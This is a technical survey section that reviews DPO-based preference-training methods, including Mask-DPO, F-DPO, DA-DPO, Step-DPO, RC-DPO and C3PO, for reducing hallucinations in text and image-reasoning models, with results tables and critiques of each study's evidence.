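In a pilot study with Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues found that preference training can make a model less factual even when the chosen texts are more accurate than the rejected ones. When they used FActScore to choose between the model's own biographies, training raised precision from 39.1% to 41.6%. They then used biographies written with the help of a search system as the chosen texts and the model's unaided biographies as the rejected ones. The chosen biographies were much more accurate, but precision fell to 23.5%, and false claims rose from 22.0 to 34.9 per biography. The chosen texts were off-policy, and the model apparently learned to write as if it had looked things up.

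### Ignoring the wrong sentences

Most long responses mix true and false sentences. Suppose the chosen response gives a bridge's opening and closing dates correctly but wrongly names Orr as the designer, while the rejected one makes two false claims and correctly says that the bridge is stone. Standard DPO then pushes up the probability of the whole chosen response, including the false sentence about Orr, and pushes down the probability of the whole rejected response, including the true sentence about stone.

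Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave both of these sentences out of the loss. An annotator model called ANAH-v2 first labels each sentence as true or false. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta h_{\text{mask}})$, where

$$h_{\text{mask}}=\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{true in } y_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}-\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{false in } y_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}.$$

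The probability of each sentence $s$ is conditional on the prompt and all earlier sentences, including those the loss ignores. The method stops rewarding the sentence about Orr in the chosen response but doesn't penalize it. FSPO, described earlier, trains against such sentences.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. They scored the answers with ANAH-v2 and also with FActScore, which had played no part in the labeling:

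| Training | ANAH-v2 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Standard DPO, same labels | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The two checkers rank the models in the same order but give different sizes for the improvement. Mask-DPO gained 28 points on ANAH-v2, 9 of them from the mask, but only 6 points on FActScore, 2 of them from the mask. ANAH-v2 also labeled the training pairs, so the model may have learned to avoid what ANAH-v2 in particular flags. The two checkers' scores for the untrained model's answers also differ by 30 points, partly because ANAH-v2 scores whole sentences and FActScore scores single claims.

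### Corrections and inserted errors

Correcting only the factual error in a response creates a pair that differs in accuracy but not in length or tone, which keeps DPO from learning to prefer longer or more confident text instead. For example, a person or a stronger model changes "James Orr" to "Ada Holm" and leaves the rest alone. OPA-DPO, described earlier, uses corrections of this kind. The editor has to know the right answer, though, and if the model hasn't already learned it, training may teach the model to guess.

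Developers can also build a pair by inserting errors into a correct answer. A language model rewrites the answer with a few plausible mistakes, and the rewrite becomes the rejected response. This takes little work, and the developer knows which response is worse without checking facts. But the model being trained might never have made those mistakes, and it may learn to avoid the style of artificial errors instead of its own false claims.

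### F-DPO

Factuality-aware DPO (F-DPO), which Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, combines ordinary preference data with responses that contain deliberately inserted errors. The team started with Skywork, a general dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each response as factual or hallucinated. They also had a language model rewrite factual responses to include two or three subtle errors each. After balancing, the dataset had 45,000 pairs: 20,000 with one factual and one hallucinated response, 15,000 with two factual responses, and 10,000 with two hallucinated responses.

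F-DPO then makes two changes to standard DPO. The first is label flipping. If the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the two swap places, so "The plaque doesn't name a designer" now beats "James Orr". The second is a factuality margin in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h-\lambda\,\Delta)\big).$$

$h$ is again the margin before multiplication by β. After flipping, $\Delta$ is 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 if both responses have the same label. When $\Delta$ is 0, the loss is the standard one. The penalty $\lambda$ is 100 in the main experiments.

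Subtracting $\lambda$ changes how strongly and for how long a pair moves the model, but not the direction. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report β, but if it is the usual 0.1, a pair with $\Delta=1$ starts with a weight of $\sigma(10)$, almost exactly 1, instead of 0.5. Its weight falls to 0.1 only when $h$ reaches 122, compared with 22 in standard DPO, so in practice it would barely fall. This would explain why values of $\lambda$ from 50 to 100 gave similar results, since the starting weight is already 0.99 at 50. A nearly constant weight would also make F-DPO similar to unlikelihood training, the unweighted method that made a 2023 model repeat the word "when". F-DPO didn't break down like this, perhaps because the learning rate was low, but the paper doesn't report whether the chosen responses became less likely.

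The team trained seven open models. GPT-4o-mini then rated each model's answers for factuality from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers on held-out prompts from the same dataset and on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts:

| Model | Held-out: before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
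| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

On the held-out prompts, standard DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more. F-DPO did better than standard DPO on all seven, and better than the original model on all but Gemma-2-2B. The gains are much less clear on AlpacaEval, where F-DPO beat standard DPO on six models but beat the original model on only four. So outside its own dataset, F-DPO mostly undid the harm caused by training on ordinary preference pairs.

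The best-known result, the fall in Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, is the hardest to interpret. The model can answer with or without a chain of thought, and the paper doesn't state which mode the team used. Before training, its hallucination rate was 25 times as high on the held-out prompts as on AlpacaEval, by far the largest gap among the seven models. GPT-4o-mini also rated 49% of its held-out answers as inadequate, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval. Something other than factual errors may have caused these poor results, such as a chain of thought that reached the length limit before the answer. On AlpacaEval, F-DPO raised the model's hallucination rate from 1.7% to 3.0%. That increase is only about ten answers and could be chance, but there is no sign of the fivefold improvement seen on the held-out prompts.

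In an ablation on the same model, flipping alone lowered the held-out rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%, and both together lowered it to 8.4%. Without flipping, the margin also nearly removes the misordered pairs, which reward hallucination. For those pairs $\Delta$ is −1, so the formula adds 100 to $h$, and with β at 0.1 their weight drops to 0.00005. The ablation therefore can't show how much of the margin's larger effect comes from removing these pairs and how much comes from the extra weight on the correct ones. For Gemma-2-9B, flipping alone worked slightly better than the two changes together.

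The strongest evidence from outside the dataset comes from TruthfulQA, which can be scored without GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Qwen2.5-14B picked the one correct answer 47.2% of the time with standard DPO and 58.5% with F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before either method was applied.

### When the checker is wrong

GPT-4o-mini labeled F-DPO's training data without consulting any source, and it also judged the results. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8. This supports the ranking of the models, but it doesn't measure how many training labels were wrong. GPT-4o-mini produced those labels with a different and much stricter prompt.

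That prompt instructed the judge to mark any vague, incomplete or unverifiable response as hallucinated, so the judge might mark "The plaque doesn't name a designer" as hallucinated because it is incomplete. If the judge also misses that "James Orr" is false, label flipping turns a correct preference for the honest answer into a preference for the invented one. The margin then gives this pair extra weight.

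Even a fairly accurate checker creates many false contrasts. If it mislabels 10% of responses at random, it will give different labels to 18% of the pairs whose responses are equally factual ($2\times0.9\times0.1$). F-DPO would treat one response in each of these pairs as factual and the other as hallucinated. Systematic errors are worse because more data doesn't average them out. If the checker labels a common misconception as factual, pairs on that subject will reward the model for repeating it.

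More selective checking can also introduce errors. Lin and colleagues tried excluding from their factuality score any sentences with nothing to check, such as "Of course". Precision on biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, probably because the classifier used to identify these sentences made too many mistakes.

### Easy pairs

When the rejected response contains obvious errors, a model can learn to tell it from the chosen one without becoming much better at avoiding subtle errors. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that describe images. Its main dataset has 180,000 pairs, with rejected responses that come partly from a language model inserting errors. During standard DPO, implicit rewards rose quickly on the easiest quarter of held-out pairs and stayed much lower on the hardest quarter.

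DA-DPO (Difficulty-Aware DPO) uses two existing models to estimate how easy each pair is. CLIP scores how well each response matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5 scores how likely each response is, given the image and question. A pair is easy if the chosen response scores far above the rejected one. The method combines the two models' score gaps into a single number $d$ between 0 and 1 and replaces β with $\beta(1+d)$, so the easiest pairs get almost twice the β of the hardest.

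Easy pairs affect training more at first because β also multiplies the gradient, but their influence fades sooner. With the paper's β of 0.2, the easiest pair affects training less than the hardest once $h$ passes 4.4. In the earlier β-DPO experiments, setting β separately for each pair made results worse. DA-DPO keeps β within a narrow range and uses outside models to estimate difficulty, which may be why it works better.

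The table shows the percentage of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination and the accuracy on SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding:

| Model | AMBER: before | DPO | DA-DPO | SEED-Bench: before | DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 35.7 | 28.0 | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.9 | 45.7 | 32.2 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4 | 59.0 | 51.8 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 75.6 |

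Models trained with DA-DPO hallucinated less than those trained with standard DPO in all three cases and lost less general ability. For the smallest LLaVA-1.5 model, the standard DPO figures come from weights that the dataset's creators released, so other differences in training may have affected that comparison.

The evidence that easy pairs cause the problem is weaker. Qiu and colleagues also split the data into quarters by difficulty and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each one separately. When difficulty was estimated with CLIP, the model trained on the hardest quarter hallucinated less on Object HalBench than the one trained on the easiest (41.3% against 52.7%). When it was estimated with LLaVA, the hardest quarter gave the worst result on AMBER (35.4% against 32.4% for the easiest). The researchers suspect that the hardest pairs include mislabeled ones, in which the rejected answer is right,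 so giving hard pairs more influence would also give these errors more influence.

Neither the F-DPO nor the DA-DPO experiments test whether models learn the style of inserted errors. A direct test would train one model on inserted errors and another on its own errors, matched for subject and severity, then compare how often each hallucinates.

### Does the training carry over to new topics?

A preference dataset can't cover every fact, so factuality tuning is useful only if it improves answers about things the dataset never mentions. It does, at least when the kind of task stays the same. Tian and colleagues tested their models on people and medical conditions that weren't in the preference data, and the tests of Mask-DPO also used new topics.

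Gains in factuality are harder to carry over to a different task. Gu and colleagues tested their model on biographies, a task not in its training data, and its FActScore precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Part of the gain came from making fewer claims overall. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

Gu and colleagues also compared adding topics with adding questions per topic. For the same amount of data, 2,682 topics with one question each gave an ANAH-v2 score of 69.0%, while 894 topics with three questions each gave 65.0%. With twice as much data, the advantage of more topics shrank to 1.5 points. Similar topics helped more than distant ones when they measured similarity with Llama's internal representations. Training on the nearer half of the topics gave 73.4%, and training on the farther half gave 68.9%. With another model's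 representations, the difference was below one point, about the same as for a random split.

They conclude that the training reorganizes what the model knows, so that it confuses neighboring topics less often. As further evidence, they sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the most factual one. The trained model still scored higher, at 94% against 81%, so the training had done more than make the original model's best answers more common. But ANAH-v2 both picked and scored the best answers, and its score is the share of true sentences. A model that had learned to write only safe sentences would also score higher, without any change in what it knows about the topic.

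## Does preference tuning correct the reasoning or only the final answer?

The methods described so far mostly label a finished answer as better or worse. In a reasoning model, response-level DPO applies a single label to the chain of thought and the answer together. Training can then improve the answer while the chain of thought still contains claims that the image or document doesn't support.

### One label for a whole response

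Suppose a reasoning model is asked how long an old stone bridge carried traffic. It correctly reads 1894 and 1962 from a plaque, but subtracts wrongly and answers "78 years". A checker rejects this response in favor of another that gives the correct answer, 68. Standard DPO penalizes the true sentences in a rejected response along with the false ones, which is the problem that Mask-DPO addresses. The same applies to reasoning steps, so the update pushes down the two correct readings with the same weight as the false subtraction. It also pushes down the last step, which follows correctly from the mistake.

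Some of this damage cancels out because the chosen response contains the same two dates, so training raises the probability of those readings in the chosen response while lowering it in the rejected one. The cancellation is only partial when the wording or order differs. In a rejected chain of forty steps with a single error, most of the reduction in probability falls on correct steps.

Step-level DPO compares alternative next steps after the same partial solution. Let $p$ be the opening that two responses share, and let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the better and the worse next step. Each partial response has an implicit reward with two parts, one for the opening and one for the step:

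$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x,p)}.$$

The first part is identical for both, so it drops out of the difference and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x,p)}\right).$$

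The step-level loss is the ordinary DPO loss with the shared opening moved into the prompt. Ordinary DPO would also cancel a shared opening if two responses happened to begin with exactly the same words. Step-level training differs in its data, because its pairs are built to share an opening and end after the first step that differs. Likelihood displacement is still possible, because both steps can become less likely together.

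### Step-DPO

Most later work of this kind builds on *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method for mathematics. The model first solves problems in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4 or a person then finds the first wrong step in each solution, which becomes the rejected step. The model writes several new continuations from the correct steps before it, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen step.

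One of their examples asks for the smallest positive number that, when added to 4609, gives the same remainder as 2104 after division by 12. The first three steps correctly reduce the problem to finding the remainder of −2505. In the fourth, the model adds 12 × 210 to −2505 and gets 30 instead of 15. The replacement step divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to reach the right answer, 3. The rejected step used a sound method but got the arithmetic wrong, so even a single step can be partly correct.

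The team compared the two forms of DPO on 5,000 training examples. These are the accuracies on MATH, in percent:

| Model | SFT only | Response-level DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

Step-DPO did better on both models, but with 5,000 test problems, each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The result for the larger model is more convincing. Using the 7B model's own steps as the chosen steps also worked slightly better than using GPT-4's corrections (55.8% against 55.1%), which is consistent with the findings on on-policy data.

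Lai and colleagues present the method as a way to improve factuality, but they measured only whether final answers were right. Their models also wrote short, numbered solutions, whereas a reasoning model may make a mistake, write "wait, let me check" and correct it. In that case, the first error isn't obviously the step to train against.

### Labels that still come from the answer

Many later methods change which steps are labeled and what assigns the labels. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses a process reward model (a network that scores individual steps) to learn from every step instead of only the first error. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists others that find preference pairs by tree search, have a language model judge each step, or change a step to see whether the failure goes away. *GPO* (2025) trains from the steps that most affect the outcome,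 and its DPO version beat ordinary DPO by 1 to 7 points on all seven scores in its comparison.

Scores of this kind don't show whether the steps became better grounded, and a theorem in *GPO* suggests why the steps might not have. A step's advantage $A$ is how much it changes the expected reward, compared with the model's average from that point. If preferences between next steps follow their advantages, the optimal policy multiplies each step's reference probability by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the formula for $\pi^*$ with the advantage in place of the reward.

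If the reward is 1 for a right final answer, consider a point in the reasoning from which the model answers correctly 60% of the time. If the model then misreads 1894 as 1904, its chance of a right answer falls to zero. The advantage of that step is −0.6, and with β = 0.1 its weight shrinks by a factor of about 400. If the model instead invents a train crossing the bridge, the chance stays at 60%, so the advantage is zero and the step keeps its weight. Training on these labels removes steps that spoil the answer but keeps invented details that don't affect it.

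Automatic labels often judge a step by whether it leads to a correct final answer. In the Step-DPO baseline of *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a step counts as correct if at least eight completions sampled from that point are consistent with a correct final answer, so the step with the invented train would be labeled correct.

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, nevertheless concludes that training on step-level preferences produces more faithful reasoning than training on final answers. One of its main examples is Pang and colleagues' iterative method, which it describes as penalizing incorrect intermediate steps. But Pang and colleagues labeled whole solutions by their final answers, so their experiments can't support that conclusion.

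### Counting ungrounded steps

A few studies from 2026 do check the chain itself, though the most detailed one uses online reinforcement learning. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, gave small reasoning models a news article and a question about it, from a dataset called NewsQA. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every sentence of the chain against the article. (The paper calls a supported sentence "faithful", which is a different sense from whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer.) The table gives the percentage of responses that passed each check:

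| Model | Answer grounded | Every sentence of the chain grounded | Every key sentence grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | 67.4 | 6.0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0 | 28.4 | 52.9 |

The second column makes the chains look worse than they are, because one ungrounded sentence fails the whole chain. When the 1.5B model's answer was right, about 21% of its sentences were ungrounded. If errors fell independently at that rate, a twelve-sentence chain would be fully grounded only 6% of the time. Some sentences are also just transitions. The last column deals with this by counting only the sentences that matter most to the answer, which Nie and colleagues identified by removing steps, and the chain still does worse than the answer.

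Even when the final answer is right, an ungrounded sentence in the reasoning can reveal a misreading that would cause errors on other questions. To test this, the team had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the details that the chains had got wrong. The 1.5B model's answers failed 59% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B's failed 49%. These rates overstate the problem because the team kept only the question that produced the most errors out of five for each article. Still, they show that models often misread an article even when they answer the original question correctly.

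The team then trained the 1.5B model with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final answer. During training, the model's answers became better grounded, but its reasoning chains got worse. This is the clearest evidence that rewarding only the answer can harm a text model's reasoning, but nobody has shown the same pattern for DPO.

The proposed remedy, FaithRL, resembles an online form of step-level DPO. A verifier checks the reasoning chain sentence by sentence and cuts it off at the first ungrounded sentence, and the model then writes a new continuation from the grounded part. If the old and new versions earn rewards $R$ and $R'$, the shared opening effectively receives their average, the old ending receives $-(R'-R)/2$, and the new ending receives $+(R'-R)/2$. FaithRL also scores each sentence directly.

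With the full method, the share of ungrounded sentences in the 1.5B model's reasoning chains fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. A different model from the training verifier judged these results, which makes the gain more credible. Across five datasets, the share of grounded answers rose from 66.2% to 79.8%. It reached only 67.2% without the second continuation, so comparing two continuations of the same opening seems to matter more than scoring sentences.

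Scoring sentences can reward a model for true statements that add nothing, and Nie and colleagues had to penalize sentences that repeat earlier ones. *FaithRL* (2026) describes a different method with the same name that also works on individual steps. It raised the share of supported steps from 51.4% to 82.5%, measured on the responses sampled during training.

*HII-DPO* (2026) is a DPO method that comes close to this kind of step-level correction, for models that describe images. It uses pairs of the model's own descriptions that are identical up to one sentence, where one version is accurate and the other names something absent from the image. Its labels depend on what the image shows, so it would penalize a sentence that mentions a train not in the image, even if the question was about dates.

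### Where response-level DPO has its effect

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, directly examined how the effect of response-level DPO differs between the reasoning chain and the answer. They used OPA-DPO, which first fine-tunes a model on corrected responses, to train reasoning models that take images as input. During training, the gap between the policy's and the reference model's preferences grew faster for the answer than for the chain.

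They then trained an answer-only variant, in which the chosen and rejected responses share the same chain but have different answers. The chain cancels from the loss, just as a shared opening does. Responses from this variant included objects absent from the image about as often as responses from full OPA-DPO, and they conclude that response-level DPO mostly learns preferences between answers.

That is plausible, but similar scores could also mean that neither version had much effect. OPA-DPO had little effect on some of these models. The comparison would be more informative for a model on which response-level DPO clearly worked.

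Kong and colleagues also scored the reasoning chain and the answer separately after OPA-DPO training. The chain still named more objects that were absent from the image than the answer did, and the score for the whole response was close to the chain's score. The answer named an absent object only when the chain did too.

Those observations are not fully independent, because a whole response counts as hallucinated if either the reasoning chain or the answer names an absent object. If the answer never does so unless the chain does too, the whole response and the chain must have the same score. The link between errors in the chain and errors in the answer also doesn't prove that they spread from one to the other, since a cluttered image could cause mistakes in both.

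### RC-DPO

The method that Kong and colleagues propose is Reasoning-Conditioned DPO (RC-DPO). It starts from the fact that the model writes a chain $c$ first and then an answer $a$, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

$$\pi(c,a\mid x)=\pi(c\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,c).$$

Now take one good answer $a_w$ and put it after two different chains, a grounded one $c_w$ and a damaged one $c_l$. The log of the ratio between the two responses splits into two terms:

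$$\log\frac{\pi(c_w,a_w\mid x)}{\pi(c_l,a_w\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi(c_w\mid x)}{\pi(c_l\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid x,c_w)}{\pi(a_w\mid x,c_l)}.$$

The first term compares how likely the model is to write each chain. The second compares how likely the same answer is after each of them. RC-DPO keeps the response-level loss and adds a DPO loss for the second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid x,c_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid x,c_l)}\right).$$

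The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}}$, with both β and λ set to 0.1.

The added loss trains how the answer depends on the chain, but it doesn't include $\pi(c\mid x)$, the probability of writing a grounded chain. Suppose the right answer's log-probability under the reference model is −30 after the grounded chain and −34 after the damaged one. If training leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second to −44, the margin is $0.1\times10=1$ and this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The model is now less likely to give the right answer after the damaged chain, but no more likely to write the grounded chain or to give the right answer after it.

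Kong and colleagues omit the first term because the response-level loss already contains a term of the same form. But they also found that response-level DPO neglects the chain, so they are relying on a term they found too weak to make grounded chains sufficiently more common. The added loss can affect the chains only indirectly, through the weights that chain and answer share.

The training data may do some of the work instead. It has three stages:

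1. The model answers 10,000 questions under a prompt that tells it to reason in numbered steps, use only what is clearly visible and avoid guessing. SFT then trains it on these outputs.
2. For each of 5,000 questions, a tree search tries out different reasoning steps, up to three at each point. A second model, Qwen3-VL, scores complete responses for hallucination, and the best one becomes the chosen response.
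3. The rejected chain is an ordinary sample with a fifth of its words deleted. These are the words that draw most heavily on the image, according to the model's attention weights.

A rejected chain is therefore a text with missing words. Deleting "boat" from a correct sentence leaves it incomplete but doesn't produce a false claim about a train. As with other easy pairs, the model could learn to tell incomplete sentences from complete ones without learning much about its own hallucinations.

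### Results on four reasoning models

Kong and colleagues had four 7-billion-parameter models describe 300 photographs. The table gives the percentage of captions that name at least one object not in the photograph (the CHAIR score for whole captions). RLAIF-V, the method that compares the model's own samples, is a second baseline.

| Model | Untrained | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
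| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.3 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

"Untrained" means before any preference training. RC-DPO has the lowest rate on every model. With 300 images, each figure has a sampling error of almost three points. The rise from 36.7% to 40.0% under OPA-DPO is ten captions and could be chance, as could RC-DPO's eight-caption lead over OPA-DPO on OpenVLThinker. RC-DPO's drop on R1-Onevision is 45 captions, too large to be explained by sampling error.

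OPA-DPO cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER by about two thirds, but it looks much weaker on these reasoning models. On AMBER's description task, it lowered R1-Onevision's rate only from 35.6% to 32.8%, left MM-Eureka's almost unchanged, and raised ThinkLite-VL's from 18.3% to 25.2%. RC-DPO brought the three models' rates to 20.8%, 16.2% and 15.2%, but their descriptions also covered fewer of the objects actually in the images.

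OPA-DPO may have harmed R1-Onevision on another test, but it clearly improved the model's results on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether a named object is in an image. Half of the named objects are absent. When the absent objects were chosen at random, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 85.5% with OPA-DPO and to 87.3% with RC-DPO.

Recognizing an object on request is a different skill from leaving it out of a description, which could explain part of the disagreement. The format of the answers may explain more. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper by several of the same researchers, found almost no gain for R1-Onevision on POPE, with 83.6% before training and 83.9% after OPA-DPO. It also reports that R1-Onevision doesn't always begin with "yes" or "no" as instructed on AMBER's yes/no questions, so a second model extracts the answer. Before OPA-DPO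 training, the model scored 81.5% on those questions in this paper, against 70.2% in the RC-DPO paper. I suspect the RC-DPO paper used stricter scoring that marked many correct but badly formatted replies as wrong, and that OPA-DPO partly taught the model to use the right format.

The design also leaves the cause of RC-DPO's advantage uncertain. OPA-DPO and RLAIF-V were made for models that don't write a chain of thought, so the RC-DPO paper compares against its own adapted versions. RC-DPO also has its own fine-tuning stage, which teaches the model to reason in short, cautious steps. The ablation removed the added loss, the tree search and the word deletion in turn. Each removal led the model to mention more absent objects, and removing the loss had the largest effect. The ablation didn't test the fine-tuning stage separately, so some of the large gap between RC-DPO and OPA-DPO may come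 from the new reasoning format.

### C3PO trains the chain's own probability

*Seeing Through the Chain*, which appeared a few months before RC-DPO, trains the reasoning chain directly. Its method, C3PO (Chain-of-Thought Compression and Contrastive Preference Optimization), was motivated by a measurement of attention, the weights that govern how much each earlier token influences the next. Two reasoning models gave less attention to the image, and more to text, than the model they were built from. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that long chains dilute visual information.

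The first stage therefore shortens the reasoning chain. A tool called LLMLingua-2 scores how much each token contributes, and the researchers delete the lowest-scoring tenth, mostly function words and transitions. SFT then trains the model on the shortened chains paired with the model's original answers, which adds no new information about the images.

The second stage uses preference pairs. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, corrects the chain with as few changes as possible, and the researchers shorten the result and attach the dataset's reference answer. Against this chosen response they set three rejected ones: the model's normal output, its output when random masks cover 30% of the image, and its output when a prompt instructs it to make things up. The first of the two preference losses compares only the chains,

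$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RE}}=-\sum_{c_l}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the three rejected chains. This is the term that RC-DPO leaves to the response-level loss. The second is ordinary DPO on chain and answer together. A third term, called an anchor, discourages the chosen response from becoming less likely than under the reference model.

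Fang and colleagues also used 300 photographs and measured the share of captions with an absent object:

| Model | Untrained | OPA-DPO | Compression only | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0 | 41.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 |
| MM-R1 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 41.7 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 38.0 |

C3PO improved all five models by 1.7 to 5.4 points. Most of these gains are too small to be certain for any single model, but it is encouraging that all five improved. Compression accounts for nearly all of the improvement on MM-Eureka and MM-R1. On R1-Onevision, compression made results worse, but the preference stage more than made up for the loss.

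The ablation on Orsta-R1 tests whether training the chain separately helps. The hallucination rate rose from 35.3% to 37.3% without the chain loss, to 37.7% without the anchor, and to 39.7% without ordinary DPO on the whole response. A difference of two points is six captions. The share of sentences that GPT-4o mini judged to be hallucinated also rose, from 26.3% to 28.8% without the chain loss and to 29.4% without the response-level loss. The chain loss probably helps, but it doesn't replace the comparison of whole responses. Fang and colleagues warn that training on chains alone can also harm the format and quality of the answer.

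They chose the weight of the response-level loss separately for each model based on benchmark scores, which may make the results slightly too favorable. The paper's theory adds little support because it assumes what the experiments would have to establish. It proves that shortening and correcting a chain improve a quantity that trades off brevity against information about the right answer. But the proof for shortening assumes that the deleted words carry no further information about the answer, and the proof for correction assumes that the corrected chain carries more than the original.

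Neither paper compares RC-DPO and C3PO under the same conditions, and their test set-ups clearly differ. Before training, MM-Eureka scores 34.0% in one paper and 44.0% in the other, and ThinkLite-VL differs by eleven points. R1-Onevision does start at 36.7% in both, and RC-DPO reduces this by 15.0 points, compared with 1.7 for C3PO. If the loss were what mattered, C3PO should have the advantage, because its loss trains the chain's own probability. The result fits better with the idea that RC-DPO gains from its searched chains and its cautious step format.

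### From images to text

The algebra in these papers applies to any model that writes a reasoning chain before its answer, but the size of the effects may differ on other tasks because image description is an unusual kind of reasoning. In one sample output from the RC-DPO paper, RLAIF-V's version of MM-Eureka describes a butternut squash and two bananas on a kitchen counter in its chain, then repeats the description almost word for word as its answer. When the chain is a draft of the answer like this, nearly every object in the answer must already be in the chain.

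Even in image tasks, the answer can add claims that are not in the reasoning. In the same example, OPA-DPO's reasoning chain describes the counter plainly, but its answer says the squash and bananas were arranged as a human figure to be funny. A score that counts absent objects does not measure this kind of embellishment.

Questions about a text usually have a short answer after a long chain, so one can more easily be grounded when the other is not than with captions. In the NewsQA test, the 1.5B model gave a grounded answer two thirds of the time, although its chain almost always contained at least one ungrounded sentence. Removing ungrounded sentences from chains might therefore improve answers less than it does for captions. Labels based on answers would also provide less information about the chain.

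The training data would need changes too. RC-DPO deletes the words that depend most on the image, and C3PO hides part of the image. For questions about a document, a developer could hide passages instead. When a model answers from memory, there is nothing to hide, so someone has to check each claim in its reasoning against an outside source.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports a finding about text that is encouraging for step-level DPO. It examines reasoning chains that led to wrong answers. A second model locates the hallucinated step and, if the step states a false fact, turns it into a separate question. The model that made the mistake answered this question correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples. For example, it might state in the middle of a long chain that Orr designed a bridge, yet name Holm when asked directly who designed it.

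DPO can do little for facts to which the reference model gives almost no probability. It is more promising for errors on facts the model can recall, because the model may already write the correct step in some of its continuations, and Step-DPO could find it by sampling new ones. The 70% figure is an upper estimate of such cases, since rewriting a step as a question can give away part of the answer. The paper uses the finding to motivate a version of GRPO that rewards steps on which several responses agree. The step-level DPO studies on text discussed here measured accuracy, and none reports how many ungrounded steps remained.

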